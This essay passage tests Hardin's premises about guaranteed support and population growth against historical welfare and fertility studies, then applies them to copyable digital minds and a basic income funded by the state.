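A copy of a trained digital worker would meet the condition more easily than a child does, at least at first. It needs no upbringing and can start paying tax on its first day, so rapid growth would not fill the society with members too young to work. Suppose the floor for a digital mind is computing power worth 1 unit a year, and the state takes 40 per cent of all income. A copy whose work adds 10 units a year to the economy would generate 4 units in tax, paid by itself or by others, and draw 1. A million such copies would therefore leave more tax revenue to fund the floor for everyone else.

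That lasts only while land, energy and customers grow as fast as the number of copies, because otherwise each additional copy adds less output. At a tax rate of 40 per cent, a copy that adds less than 2.5 units of output costs the fund more than it brings in.

A state that taxes only wages would reach the limit sooner, because a new worker can lower everyone else's pay. If 1,000 copies earn 10 units each and the next one lowers the wage to 9.99, the total wage bill stays at about 10,000. Tax receipts do not rise, but the state has one more guaranteed minimum to pay. Employers now pay less for the same work, and a tax on profits would recover some of their gain.

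The calculation should also include human workers who lose their jobs to copies. If a person goes from paying in 15 units a year to drawing 10, the fund loses 25 units a year. It would take nine copies with a surplus of 3 units each to cover that loss, though any extra tax employers pay on the money they save would offset part of it.

Higher taxes could postpone the limit. At a rate of 80 per cent, the state would break even on a copy that added 1.25 units. But once another copy's work is worth less than 1 unit, even a 100 per cent tax would not cover its floor. The state would have to make up the difference from another source, such as rent on land or on the computers that run the copies, and the society would again be dividing a limited fund among a growing number of members.

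## Whether guaranteed support raises births

Newcomers who draw more from a fund than they add can exhaust it only if enough of them arrive. Hardin's fourth premise is that public support will bring that many, because some parents will have more children than they can support once others share the cost. He gave no figures for this. Economists and historians have since looked for the effect in several countries, starting with studies of a law that Malthus attacked.

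### The English Old Poor Law

Until 1834, anyone in England who could not earn enough to live on had a right to relief from the local parish, which taxed the occupiers of land and houses to pay for it. According to *Welfare Reform, 1834* (Clark and Page, 2008), about 9 per cent of the population received relief at some point in each year from 1813 to 1815. Most relief went to people living in their own homes, and in many parishes it included allowances for labourers with large families.

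Malthus thought these allowances removed any reason to be prudent about marriage, "because the parish is bound to provide for all who are born". He expected labourers to marry earlier, their children to glut the labour market, and the poor to become poorer. The royal commission that recommended reform in 1834 agreed, writing that a single labourer on a subsistence wage "has only to marry, and it increases".

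The historian James Huzel used records from individual parishes in 1980 to test Malthus's claim that allowances raised births. He found that births and marriages rose in most of 22 parishes after they abolished allowances. In Kent, he compared 11 parishes that paid both child allowances and wage supplements with 18 that paid neither, and also sorted 49 parishes by their rules on child allowances. The paying parishes tended to have fewer births and more infant deaths. Huzel concluded that Malthus had the relationship between allowances and births backwards.

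Boyer (1989), in *Malthus Was Right After All*, objected that Huzel had not allowed for other differences between parishes. A parish might have stopped paying allowances because wages had risen and labourers no longer needed help. Higher wages would also have made it easier to marry, so births could rise after abolition even if allowances had encouraged them.

Boyer studied births from 1826 to 1830 in 214 parishes in south-eastern England. An allowance was usually 1.5 shillings a week for each child from the third, fourth or fifth onwards, and each allowance added about 14 per cent to a farm labourer's yearly earnings. He used regression, a statistical method, to estimate the effect of allowances on births separately from the effects of other factors, including wages, infant deaths, population density and the shortage of houses.

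| Allowance begins with | Value of the allowance for that child, as a share of one year's earnings | Births compared with parishes paying none | Same comparison, without correcting for miscounted births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third child | 63% | 25% higher | 13% higher |
| Fourth child | 34% | 17% higher | 11% higher |
| Fifth child or later | 0% | 17% higher | 9% higher |

The values in the second column assume that births came two and a half years apart and that the parish counted only children under ten. On those assumptions, a family in a parish that paid from the fifth child received nothing when that child was born, because the eldest had just turned ten. Yet births were as high in these parishes as in those that paid from the fourth child. Boyer suggests that these parishes may have used a higher age limit, or that families had children closer together to qualify, but he had no data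 to check either. Parishes with allowances may also have differed from the rest in some way he did not measure, in which case the estimates for the third and fourth child are probably too high as well.

He tested whether large families had led parishes to adopt allowances, and found no sign that they had. That test is valid only if a parish's distance from London and its share of farm workers affected births only through the allowances. He also had to count births per family, because the 1831 census did not record how many women were of childbearing age.

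Boyer applied his main estimates to all of England and concluded that child allowances raised the birth rate by 14.2 per cent in 1824 and by 8.7 per cent in 1832, when fewer parishes paid them.

Thirty years later, Wrigley and Smith (2019), in *Malthus and the Poor Law*, re-examined what Malthus had said about marriage. They used the 1851 census, the first to classify the English by age, sex and marital status together, to compare counties that had many farm labourers and generous allowances with other counties. The marriage patterns showed that "Malthus was mistaken". This is good evidence against the idea that allowances raised births by encouraging marriage, but weaker evidence against Boyer's result, since married couples may have had more children without marrying any earlier. Counties are also large units for studying a policy that varied between neighbouring parishes, and the allowances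 had officially ended seventeen years before the census.

### After the reform of 1834

The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 required able-bodied applicants to enter a workhouse to receive relief. Spending changed little in parishes that had spent little before the Act. In parishes that had spent more than £0.60 per inhabitant a year, average spending fell from £1.07 to £0.68. If allowances had been sustaining births, population should have grown more slowly where the cuts were deepest.

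Clark and Page tested this in 6,948 rural parishes. Parishes with large cuts in relief grew faster, not slower, between 1831 and 1841, but new jobs could explain this, since they would both attract people and reduce the need for relief. To remove that influence, Clark and Page predicted each parish's cut from its spending before the reform, and the link with population growth disappeared. Their best estimate was that a cut worth 5 per cent of wages, twice the average cut, would leave the population 0.7 per cent smaller by 1841.

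However, population is an imprecise measure of births. If ending allowances cut births from 35 to 31 a year per thousand people, a parish would be about 2 per cent smaller after five years than if allowances had continued, and a little migration could hide the difference. Clark and Page also suspect that farmers raised wages to make up for the lost relief. Families as a whole might then have been no poorer, although a wage, unlike an allowance, does not rise when a child is born.

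The cuts in relief did affect child survival. Green, Mesevage and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The new poor law and the health of the population of England and Wales* that the cuts raised deaths between the ages of one and four by 8 to 10 per cent. This is very close to the check Hardin described, in which parents with too many children lose some of them. But the effect on the number of surviving children is modest. If ten children in a hundred died at those ages before the cuts, a 10 per cent increase would mean eleven deaths, so relief would have added about one survivor per hundred.

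### Price, income and old age

A guaranteed minimum can affect births in three ways, and the English comparisons measure mainly one of them.

A payment that arrives only if a child is born lowers the price of that child. Suppose a child costs its parents 20 units a year and the state pays 5. The parents now pay 15, so a couple willing to pay 16 but not 20 for another child will have one. This price effect should raise births, or at least not reduce them.

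If the state gives the parents 5 units a year whether or not they have another child, the child still costs 20, but they can more easily afford it. Boyer found that a 10 per cent rise in labourers' income was associated with 4.4 per cent more births. On that estimate, an allowance worth 14 per cent of earnings would raise births by about 6 per cent through income alone, so most of his 25 per cent increase would have to come from the allowance lowering the price of a child. The working paper *Endogenous fertility in pre-transition England* cites several studies in which couples spaced births more widely after their incomes fell, although critics dispute the statistical method.

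Extra income does not necessarily lead to more children. Parents may spend it on schooling or a larger house for the children they already have, and once they see these as necessities, each additional child costs more. If the income comes from higher wages, parents also lose more pay when they take time away from work. Extra income can therefore raise births in one society and lower them in another.

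Support in old age works against the price effect. Where old people depend on their grown children, a couple may have a third or fourth child in case they lose the others. If the state promises to support the couple in old age, they no longer have that reason, and births may fall.

An income floor paid to every member for life pays something for each newborn, makes the household richer and promises the parents an income in old age. A study that compares families who are paid for a third child with families who aren't will measure the price effect but miss most of the income and old-age effects. English parishes supported the elderly whether or not they paid child allowances, so neither Huzel nor Boyer could have detected an old-age effect by comparing parishes. Malthus may therefore have been right that the allowances raised births but wrong that the Poor Law as a whole did.

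### Modern payments and cuts

American welfare payments to single parents usually rose with each additional child. In the 1990s, some states introduced family caps, which ended the extra payment for a child born while the mother was on welfare. Kearney (2004), in *Is There an Effect of Incremental Welfare Benefits on Fertility Behavior?*, compared births to women aged 15 to 34 between 1989 and 1998 across states that introduced caps at different times. She found no reduction in births and could rule out one of more than 1 per cent.

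Most women of that age were not on welfare, so the 1 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If one woman in ten had been affected, a 10 per cent fall in births among them would have lowered total births by only about 1 per cent. Kearney therefore also examined groups in which many women received welfare, and ruled out large falls in second and later births there too. In an earlier version of the paper, Kearney (2002) reported that such births rose about a year after a cap in some of these groups, including unmarried women who had not finished high school. The theory does not predict this rise, which may be due to chance.

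*Family Cap Provisions and Changes in Births and Abortions* reports that in states with caps, births fell more, and abortions rose more, among high-risk women who already had a child than among similar women who had none. The same thing happened in states that reformed welfare without a cap, so someone who looked only at states with caps could wrongly attribute the difference to the caps.

Israel provides stronger evidence for a price effect. Its government raised and then cut payments for children in large families, and the economists Alma Cohen, Rajeev Dehejia and Dmitri Romanov followed married women through these changes, from 1999 to 2005. They estimated in a 2007 working paper, an early version of their 2013 study, that the average payment for an additional child raised births by about 8 per cent. They found no effect among the richest families, for whom the money mattered least. Some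 couples may only have postponed a child, and seven years is too short to be sure how much of the change was due to timing. But the effect also appeared among women near the end of their childbearing years, who had little time left to postpone.

Britain's two-child limit, which resembled an American family cap, denied families on means-tested benefits any additional child payment for a third or later child born after April 2017. The Cato Institute's *Does Cutting Child Benefits Reduce Fertility in Larger Families?* reports that opponents expected the limit to increase poverty in larger families without much affecting births. British fertility was already falling, so comparing births before and after 2017 would exaggerate the effect. Mary Reader, Jonathan Portes and Ruth Patrick instead compared poorer families with richer ones and third births with earlier ones, and found at most a small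 decline. Their comparison would be misleading if poorer families had begun to have fewer third children for an unrelated reason. In November 2025 the government announced that it would abolish the limit from April 2026.

Alaska's program is closer to an equal share of a common fund. Since 1982 the state has paid residents, including children, a yearly dividend from its oil wealth. Nishant Yonzan, Laxman Timilsina and Inas Rashad Kelly compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began, and found that the dividend increased births and shortened the gaps between them. A family with another child receives another dividend, so the program lowers the cost of a child as well as raising income, though people often describe it as unconditional income. Alaska is also a single state, and it was going through an oil boom when the payments began, which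 makes it difficult to say what would have happened without them.

These studies suggest that a payment per child can raise births, especially among the poor, with effects ranging from too small to detect to an increase of perhaps a quarter. Hardin dismissed the UN's confidence in parents too quickly, but he was right that money can influence them.

### How much growth Hardin needs

Support can exhaust a fund only if it keeps the population growing generation after generation. A population with low mortality replaces itself when women average about 2.1 children. Britain's figure was 1.44 in 2023, according to the Cato Institute. The table shows the measured effects applied to Britain's figure and to a population that was exactly replacing itself before support began, assuming thirty years per generation.

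| Increase in births | Where the figure comes from | Children per woman, starting from 1.44 | Years to double, starting from exact replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | The largest effect of American caps that Kearney could not rule out | 1.45 | 2,100 |
| 8% | Israeli child payments | 1.56 | 270 |
| 14% | English allowances in 1824, from Boyer | 1.64 | 160 |
| 25% | English parishes that paid from the third child, from Boyer | 1.80 | 90 |

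Even the largest effect would leave a population like Britain's shrinking. Britain's fertility rate would have to rise by about 46 per cent, from 1.44 to 2.1 children per woman, to reach replacement level. It fell to the lower figure when the country already had a welfare state.

If a population is already growing, guaranteed support brings the limit closer but does not create it. A population that grows by 40 per cent each generation doubles in about 62 years. With 14 per cent more births, it doubles in about 44. A fixed fund runs out in either case, so abolishing the allowances would only have delayed this.

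Premise 4 therefore determines whether a population grows or shrinks only within a fairly narrow range of birth rates. If guaranteed support raises births by 25 per cent, that range is about 1.7 to 2.1 children per woman. A society in that range could start growing by guaranteeing support, but it would have most of a century to notice and change the rules before its population doubled.

England under the Old Poor Law had both rapid population growth and a guarantee of subsistence, so it should be a favourable case for Hardin. Relief spending rose so much between 1750 and 1820 that Boyer, in an overview of the law's history, calls the increase an explosion. But it stayed at about 2 per cent of national income from 1783 to 1834, according to a figure from the historian Peter Lindert that Clark and Page (2019) cite in *Welfare reform, 1834*. The burden was uneven, and the tax on property reached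 40 per cent in some rural parishes, which helps to explain why landowners complained. For the nation as a whole, though, relief was far from exhausting resources when Parliament cut it.

These results come from payments that covered only part of the cost of raising a child. The studies can't rule out a much larger effect from a guarantee that covered the full cost. They do show that Hardin was wrong to treat growth as the automatic result of feeding every child. His premise holds only if support reaches a certain level and the population is already close to growing.

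### Why copying may be different

Having a child requires pregnancy, birth and years of care as well as money. Suppose that parents spend 20 units a year on a child and give up time that they value at 40. A yearly payment of 10 covers half of their spending but reduces the combined total by only a sixth, from 60 to 50. One would therefore expect such a payment to raise births only modestly.

Biology also limits how far parents can respond. When Boyer tried to explain the high birth rates in parishes that paid only from the fifth child, he calculated what a family could gain by shortening the gap between births from 30 months to 21, perhaps by breastfeeding for less time. The allowance would have been worth £17.7 instead of £7.6, a difference of more than a third of a year's earnings. Even then, the family would have had to wait 21 months between births.

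A copied adult mind needs no pregnancy or upbringing, so its creator can make another without waiting for it to grow up. Suppose nearly the whole cost of a copy is computing power worth 1 unit a year. A creator who had to pay for that would stop making copies when another was worth less than 1 unit a year to him. If a guaranteed minimum of 1 unit a year paid for it instead, he would continue as long as another copy was worth more to him than the small remaining cost.

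The human effects may also be small because most people want only two or three children and would not have six even if somebody else paid for and raised them. If that is the main reason, a digital mind with a similarly limited wish for copies of itself might respond to a guarantee no more than human parents do. A firm that runs copies for profit has no such preference limiting how many it makes.

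## Whether voluntary restraint can last

Hardin thought voluntary restraint could not last. Under the heading "Conscience Is Self-Eliminating", he argued that people who restrain themselves leave fewer descendants than people who do not, so restraint gradually disappears. Most people who are free to choose now have small families, which might suggest that human numbers will stay within bounds without coercion. But Hardin's forecast covers many generations, and only about two have passed since he made it.

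### Darwin's two human types

Hardin took the argument from a speech that Charles Galton Darwin gave on the centenary of his grandfather's *On the Origin of Species*. Darwin imagined two varieties of human being: *Homo contracipiens*, which limits its births, and *Homo progenitivus*, which has a strong instinct to have children and would eventually replace the first.

The argument requires that some people keep having more surviving children than others, generation after generation, and that their children tend to do the same. *Evolution Fertility and the Ageing Population*, a working paper, sets much the same conditions but counts only genetic transmission. Hardin also counted upbringing, and asked what the point of education would be if attitudes could not pass from one generation to the next.

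His question also suggests a weakness in the argument. If children learn how many children to want, a taste for large families can spread without genes, but children can also lose that taste by learning from teachers and friends. A girl who has seven siblings, but whose classmates each have only one, may grow up to want two children.

Swedish data support the first requirement. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested whether having few children could lead to more descendants in the long run, since parents could spend more on each child and richer descendants might then raise more children of their own. Small families did have better-off descendants but, as Hardin assumed, fewer of them.

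### The fall in births

In 1968, the human population was growing fast. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates. Elonce's *El “fin del mundo” del viernes 13 de noviembre 2026* (2026) recounts that the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Hardin observed that no prosperous population had kept its growth rate at zero for any length of time. He took this as proof that no society had yet found its best size.

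Births have since fallen almost everywhere. Women had about four children each in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, and the population is already shrinking in 63 countries and territories, including Japan, Russia and China. Women have fewer than 2.1 children on average in 131 of the 237 countries and territories that the UN tracks. About 68 per cent of the world's people live in those 131, according to Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people* (2026).

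The world's population is still growing because the large generations born earlier are now having children. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) has the newest official projections, since budget cuts have delayed the next edition until 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*. The UN (2024) expects the population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80 per cent. A decade earlier, it put the chance at 30 per cent, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*.

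Some economists expect the peak much sooner. In *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (August 2026), Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick argue that births worldwide have probably already fallen too low for a generation to replace itself. In their model, the population peaks at about nine billion around 2056. Like von Foerster, they get this date by extending a trend, so it deserves some caution.

The recent figures for individual countries are more reliable. PLN Pskov's *Рождаемость в мире впервые опустилась ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, a news report on the paper, gives 0.87 children per woman in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia, 1.35 in Iran and 1.52 in Brazil. None of these countries is especially rich, and none set a legal limit on family size. China did, but compulsion cannot explain why fertility also fell in so many countries that did not use it.

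Hardin was therefore wrong about the half-century after he wrote. He expected people who were free to choose to go on having too many children, and most of them stopped. The fall in birth rates does not settle his argument about conscience, however, because most of these parents wanted fewer children for their own reasons, not for the common good. Hardin thought selection would work against a weak desire for children just as it works against conscience, so his argument still applies to these parents, but the effect he predicted would appear only several generations later.

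### Why people wanted fewer children

Sear, Lawson and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *Understanding variation in human fertility* that researchers know much more about how birth rates have varied than about why.

One explanation for falling birth rates is that fewer children die. Parents who want two surviving children need to have about three where a third of children die young, but only two where nearly all survive. Aitken (2024), in *Population decline*, adds that couples came to prefer quality to quantity, which in practice means putting more time and money into each child. A third child then costs more than it did when parents didn't expect to pay for years of schooling. Henneberg and Rühli (2026), in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, also mention families' rising economic expectations and women's growing independence.

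In the 1990s the economist Amartya Sen argued that governments should educate girls and make it easier for women to earn a living and obtain contraception, rather than force people to have fewer children. Women bear most of the burden of frequent births, so he expected them to have fewer children once they had more say. His best-known example was the Indian state of Kerala, where most women could read. Births there fell from 3.0 per woman in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991 without compulsion, a larger fall than China's over the same years under its one-child policy.

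Education cannot be the whole explanation. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall has been concentrated among poorer and less educated women. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town. The number of children women had by age 30 fell in every group, including those with no schooling. Women with no schooling may have had the same reasons as everyone else to want fewer children, or they may have copied educated neighbours. Both explanations are compatible with Sen's case against compulsion. If the women copied their neighbours, then the wish for a small family can also spread between unrelated people, which makes Hardin's second requirement harder to meet.

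None of these causes pushes births specifically towards two per woman. In *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* (2024), the economist David Weil rejects the idea that populations naturally settle at replacement. Births could keep falling, or recover if children became cheaper to raise.

### The case for a recovery

Evolution gives another reason to expect birth rates to recover. In *What if fertility decline isn't permanent?*, Burger and DeLong (2016) call it "highly suspect" to assume, as demographers often do, that a country's birth rate will stay low once it has fallen. Their reasons are that genes influence family size to some degree and that people respond to changing conditions. Their paper reviews theory and does not estimate when birth rates would rise.

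People from larger families do tend to have more children themselves, though the link is weak. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes an early study of the British upper classes, which found correlations between 0.04 and 0.21 for mothers and daughters. (A correlation of 0 means no connection, and 1 a perfect one.) Most later studies of rich countries found that the link held steady or grew stronger. France is an exception, as *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found the link only half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s.

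Even a weak link between the size of the family people grow up in and the number of children they have can matter, because large families supply more than their share of the next generation. Suppose that 50 women have one child each and another 50 have three. The average is two, but 150 of the 200 children grow up in families of three, so the average child comes from a family of 2.5. If a fifth of that extra half child carries over to the families the children go on to have, they will average 2.1 children each. The economist Jason Collins argues in *Fertility is going to go up* that a rise of only 0.1 would materially affect the size of a population.

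Since the mid-1970s, the worldwide average has fallen by about one child per woman per generation, roughly ten times as much, so an increase of 0.1 would have been hard to see. Arenberg and colleagues cite survey evidence from the economist Tom Vogl that family resemblance has had little effect on overall birth rates. Vogl also argues that the resemblance at first helped lower birth rates and only later began to slow their decline. If other causes stopped lowering birth rates and the gains of 0.1 per generation accumulated, a country at 1.5 children per woman would need about six generations, or 180 years, to return to 2.1.

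In *Correlations in fertility across generations*, Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) model people who have an inherited preference and a way of life, which they may pick up from their parents or from others. According to *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, a review of such models, 80 per cent of people start with a latent preference for small families. A way of life with few children spreads among them by imitation, and births fall. The remaining 20 per cent have more children, who inherit their preference. If parents pass on their preferences faithfully, large families eventually become the norm. Low fertility can last only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing at a high rate.

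That condition may be easier to meet than it sounds. Contraceptive pills, mass higher education and careers for married women all arrived within about a century, and each gave the children of large families a new reason to have small ones. Nobody knows whether changes like these will keep happening for another thousand years.

Collins and Lionel Page published a simpler model in 2019. As Arenberg and colleagues describe it, the number of children in each generation depends only on the number in the previous one. The model has no term for how many children people want, so a change in culture or the economy cannot alter the result. In the model, once a country has completed its fall in births, fertility rises from then on. Arenberg and colleagues object that fertility in developed countries has instead fallen over the past half-century.

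In reply to a similar objection, Collins says that he and Page take no side on what caused the fall in fertility. He argues that if people differ in how they respond to policies and incentives, and part of that difference is genetic, selection will still favour those who respond by having more children. His argument shows that selection probably pushes fertility up, but not that this effect is stronger than everything pushing fertility down.

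### Retention

Arenberg and colleagues raise two objections to these forecasts. First, a group can have more children than its neighbours and still have too few to replace itself. It then makes up a growing share of a shrinking population.

Researchers looked for groups whose high fertility was holding steady and found very few. They used surveys from 48 countries, most of them developing, where about 60 per cent of the world's births take place. In all but two of these countries, women born later had fewer children by age 30. In the United States, religious women still have more children than other women, but the number fell by about a fifth in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

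Their second point is that children leave the group they were born into. A two-group example shows how much this matters. It starts with 1,000 people in a group that doubles each generation and 99,000 in a group that shrinks by a fifth each generation. If all the children stay in the group they were born into, after five generations the first group has grown to 32,000 and the second has fallen to about 32,400. From the seventh generation, the total population is larger than the original 100,000.

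If half of the first group's children leave and adopt the lower fertility, the group never grows, because its 1,000 members have 2,000 children and only 1,000 stay. The rest of the population still loses a fifth of its number each generation but gains the 1,000 who left. It stops shrinking at 5,000, where the loss equals the gain. The first group is then one sixth of the total population of 6,000.

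The totals depend heavily on how many children stay.

| Generations passed | Total if all stay | Total if 60% stay | Total if half stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 64,000 | 39,000 | 37,000 |
| 10 | 1.03 million | 29,000 | 16,000 |
| 20 | 1.05 billion | 116,000 | 7,000 |

Retention rates of 60 and 50 per cent give similar results at first, but over time the population grows endlessly at 60 per cent and levels off at 6,000 at 50 per cent. Even at 60 per cent, the total takes almost twenty generations to regain its starting size, which for humans is nearly six hundred years.

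Arenberg and colleagues derive the same retention rule that applied to Hardin's fifth premise. If nobody joins from outside, a group that would otherwise grow by a fifth each generation must keep five sixths of its children to hold steady. People joining from outside make decline less likely but do not rule it out. In one of the paper's examples, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each and other women have 0.33. Four fifths of the daughters born into the high-fertility group stay in it, and a quarter of the other daughters join it. Although daughters closely resemble their mothers in this society, its population eventually shrinks by a little over 1 per cent each generation.

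The fraction that stays will probably change. A small religious community may keep most of its children because they know few outsiders, then lose more of them as it grows and they move to cities. Or it may keep more of them as it becomes the majority, because fewer people are left with another way of life to join. Religious Americans have tended to leave, with the share of Americans who call themselves religious falling from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

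These figures do not rule out Hardin's forecast. National surveys describe very large groups, and a community of a few thousand that doubled each generation and retained nearly all its children as members would barely appear in them. The 1 per cent in the example might be such a community. But a human community would have to maintain its birth rate and retain its children for well over a century before it affected the total population much, and most groups studied so far have not kept up their birth rates for even half that time.

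### Copies

A digital mind that copies itself exactly also passes on its wish to make copies. The copy starts with all of the original's memories and preferences, though it may change its mind later as its experiences diverge. Human parents pass on their wishes less reliably, because a child combines the genes of two parents and then spends about twenty years under the influence of other people.

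The original also keeps running after it is copied. If each mind that wants copies makes one, and only half of the copies want to make more, the number of willing copiers still grows by half each round because the originals remain. A human group that doubles each generation stops growing when half its children leave, since the parents die. Willing digital copiers multiply as long as some of the copies want to make more and nobody shuts down the originals.

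In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson (1994) compared the copying of emulated minds with human evolution. He thought selection would eventually favour people who wanted exceptionally large families, but that among humans it was too slow to keep up with economic change. Emulations could multiply as fast as factories built hardware for them, if someone paid and nobody prevented it.

A generation of digital minds could last only days. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 digital minds never copy themselves, while the other ten, and all their copies, each make one copy every ten days. After seventy days, there are 1,280 copiers, more than the 990 that never copy themselves. Darwin expected this shift to take hundreds of generations, which would be many thousands of years for humans. At ten days each, three hundred generations would take a little over eight years.

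## What changes when minds can be copied

A population that can double every ten days will reach the limit of a public fund much sooner than a human population would. Many people propose a universal basic income to support humans who lose their jobs to AI. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds have at least as strong a claim to this income as humans do, and reproduce rapidly, the state's fiscal capacity "could be quickly exhausted".

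### A basic income for copies

Digital minds are software, so anyone with a spare computer could run another copy, and manufacturers would keep building computers as long as the minds on them produced enough to pay for the hardware. Shulman and Bostrom think that population changes that would take humans several centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime. As the copies multiplied, natural resources would become scarce and wages would fall towards the cost of running a machine, as Hanson also predicts. Humans who could not live on such wages would need public support while the number of digital claimants kept growing. Shulman and Bostrom call the resulting claims on public money "effectively insatiable".

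An equal stipend would shrink below what a human needs, toward the much smaller sum that keeps a digital mind running. If the money instead went where it did the most good, most of it would go to digital minds, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

Suppose a state has 10 billion units a year to support a million humans and nine million digital minds. A human needs 5,000 units a year to live and a digital mind needs 1,000. An equal stipend comes to 1,000 units, which is enough for every digital mind but only a fifth of what a human needs. If the state instead buys as many years of life as it can, it spends 9 billion on the digital minds and has 1 billion left, enough for 200,000 of the million humans.

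*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post written for the consultancy Arb Research, objects that fairness requires neither policy. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others do not receive, and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. A state could likewise pay humans more because they need more. In the example, it would spend 5 billion on the humans and have enough left for five million digital minds. If it had to pay everyone the human rate of 5,000, it could afford only one million digital minds.

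Payment by need is therefore a real improvement, but a growing population of digital minds would fill five times as much room in just over two doublings. With nine million digital minds, the state would need 14 billion units and would again have to give someone less than they need.

The post also criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for conflating the claim that digital minds will be numerous with the claim that each will turn resources into well-being efficiently. The fiscal argument depends mostly on the first claim, because enough recipients of an equal stipend will exhaust the fund no matter how much each costs to run. Running costs matter for the policy of buying the most life, and they also determine how far an equal stipend can fall before copying is no longer profitable.

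As the post points out, the evidence that digital minds would be cheap is thin. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) collects figures that allow a rough check. Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, adopts an estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second. A recent Nvidia chip can perform 3.5 times as many on 700 watts, so a mind of that size would draw about 200 watts, not counting cooling. A human body draws about 78 watts on the 1,600 kilocalories a day that Hardin thought necessary for survival. On these figures, present chips fall far short of the 120-fold energy saving that Shulman and Bostrom imagine.

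A digital mind already looks cheap to run. At 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, 200 watts costs about $350 a year, not counting the chip. Chips are becoming about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, and at that rate the power needed would fall to a tenth in seven years. But the figure for the brain is very uncertain, and Shiller also considers minds as small as an early language model, which would need about 700 times less computing.

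Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a society which wants to keep its humans above subsistence must favour them over digital minds, restrict how digital minds reproduce, or do both. They think humans could still live very well on 0.01 per cent of the wealth that digital minds would make possible. In their later paper, they say that a safety net would need rules on reproduction in the short run for digital minds, but they concede something to Hardin's critics by placing the human version of the problem in the very long run.

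### How a floor can pay for copying

A guaranteed minimum income for digital minds could more than cover the cost of making a copy. Suppose each mind receives 10,000 units a year, costs 1,000 a year to run, and can buy the hardware for another copy for 3,000. After paying its running costs, it has 9,000 left, enough for three copies. If every copy receives the same stipend and spends it the same way, one mind becomes four in a year, sixteen in two years and just over a million in ten. The state then owes them more than 10 billion units a year, even if none of them has ever worked.

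More generally, if *s* is the stipend, *c* the yearly running cost and *h* the price of hardware for one copy, the number of minds multiplies each year by

1 + (*s* − *c*)/*h*.

With the figures above, this is 4. If the cost of hardware fell to 1,000 units per copy, it would be 10. It is 1, meaning no growth, when the stipend only just covers the running cost.

A state that divides a fixed fund equally will reach that point, even unintentionally. The next table uses the same fund of 10 billion units and the same million humans as before, but starts with 1,000 digital minds. Each mind spends everything beyond its running cost on new copies. The human population stays at a million, so some humans must have other income once the stipend is too small to live on.

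| Year | Digital minds | Equal stipend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 9,990 |
| 2 | 16,000 | 9,840 |
| 4 | 239,000 | 8,070 |
| 5 | 803,000 | 5,550 |
| 6 | 2.0 million | 3,310 |
| 8 | 5.0 million | 1,670 |
| 10 | 6.9 million | 1,260 |

Over the first two years humans lose only 1.5 per cent of their stipend, and a government that looked at the budget might see no reason to act. Four years later the stipend is too small for a human to live on. The number of digital minds eventually approaches nine million and the stipend approaches 1,000, which leaves nothing for more hardware. The original minds also end up much poorer than they started, because their copies draw on the same fund.

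A state could remove this source of money by paying digital minds only what they cost to run. But creators with money of their own could still make copies and leave the state to support them.

The cost of a guarantee can also rise while the number of working minds stays the same. A firm can delete a digital mind and immediately run a newer edition on the same hardware, and Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make such replacements frequent. Many digital minds would then die very young, though they could have lived long if somebody had paid to keep them running. Anyone who thinks dying young is a great loss, or unfair when others live long, has reason to give these minds a strong claim to support. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 minds and replaces them all every month. If the state guarantees to keep the old ones running, it will have 12,000 to support after a year, though the firm has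 never employed more than 1,000 at a time.

### Hardin's premises applied to copies

Of Hardin's premises, copying most strengthens the fourth, that some people will have more children than they can support. The largest measured effect of support on human births was an increase of about a quarter, but among digital minds a few willing creators might be enough to overwhelm a welfare system. Shulman and Bostrom assume only this much when they imagine humans with a machine that makes babies out of garden debris. The machine would bankrupt a welfare system even if only some people used it without the means to support the children.

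The third premise, that parents bear only part of the cost, also becomes stronger. Bostrom and Shulman point out that firms and states may create digital minds without any of a parent's usual sympathies. If a firm keeps what a copy earns and the public pays to run it, the firm bears hardly any of the cost.

Exact copying supports the fifth premise, because each copy starts with the original's wish to make more copies. Markets may also spread other traits. Bostrom and Shulman worry that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass" because employers want workers like it. Such a mind could spread just by agreeing whenever someone offers to copy it, even if it doesn't care about having descendants.

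Hardin's first premise, that resources are finite, holds for copies as it does for children. But his second premise, that everyone born has a claim on those resources, is much less secure for copies. No state recognises any AI system as having a claim on public funds. Shiller describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical, and Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, knew of no government with a plan for their arrival. Bostrom and Shulman leave open whether some existing systems are conscious to a degree, but such consciousness would not give them a legal right to an income.

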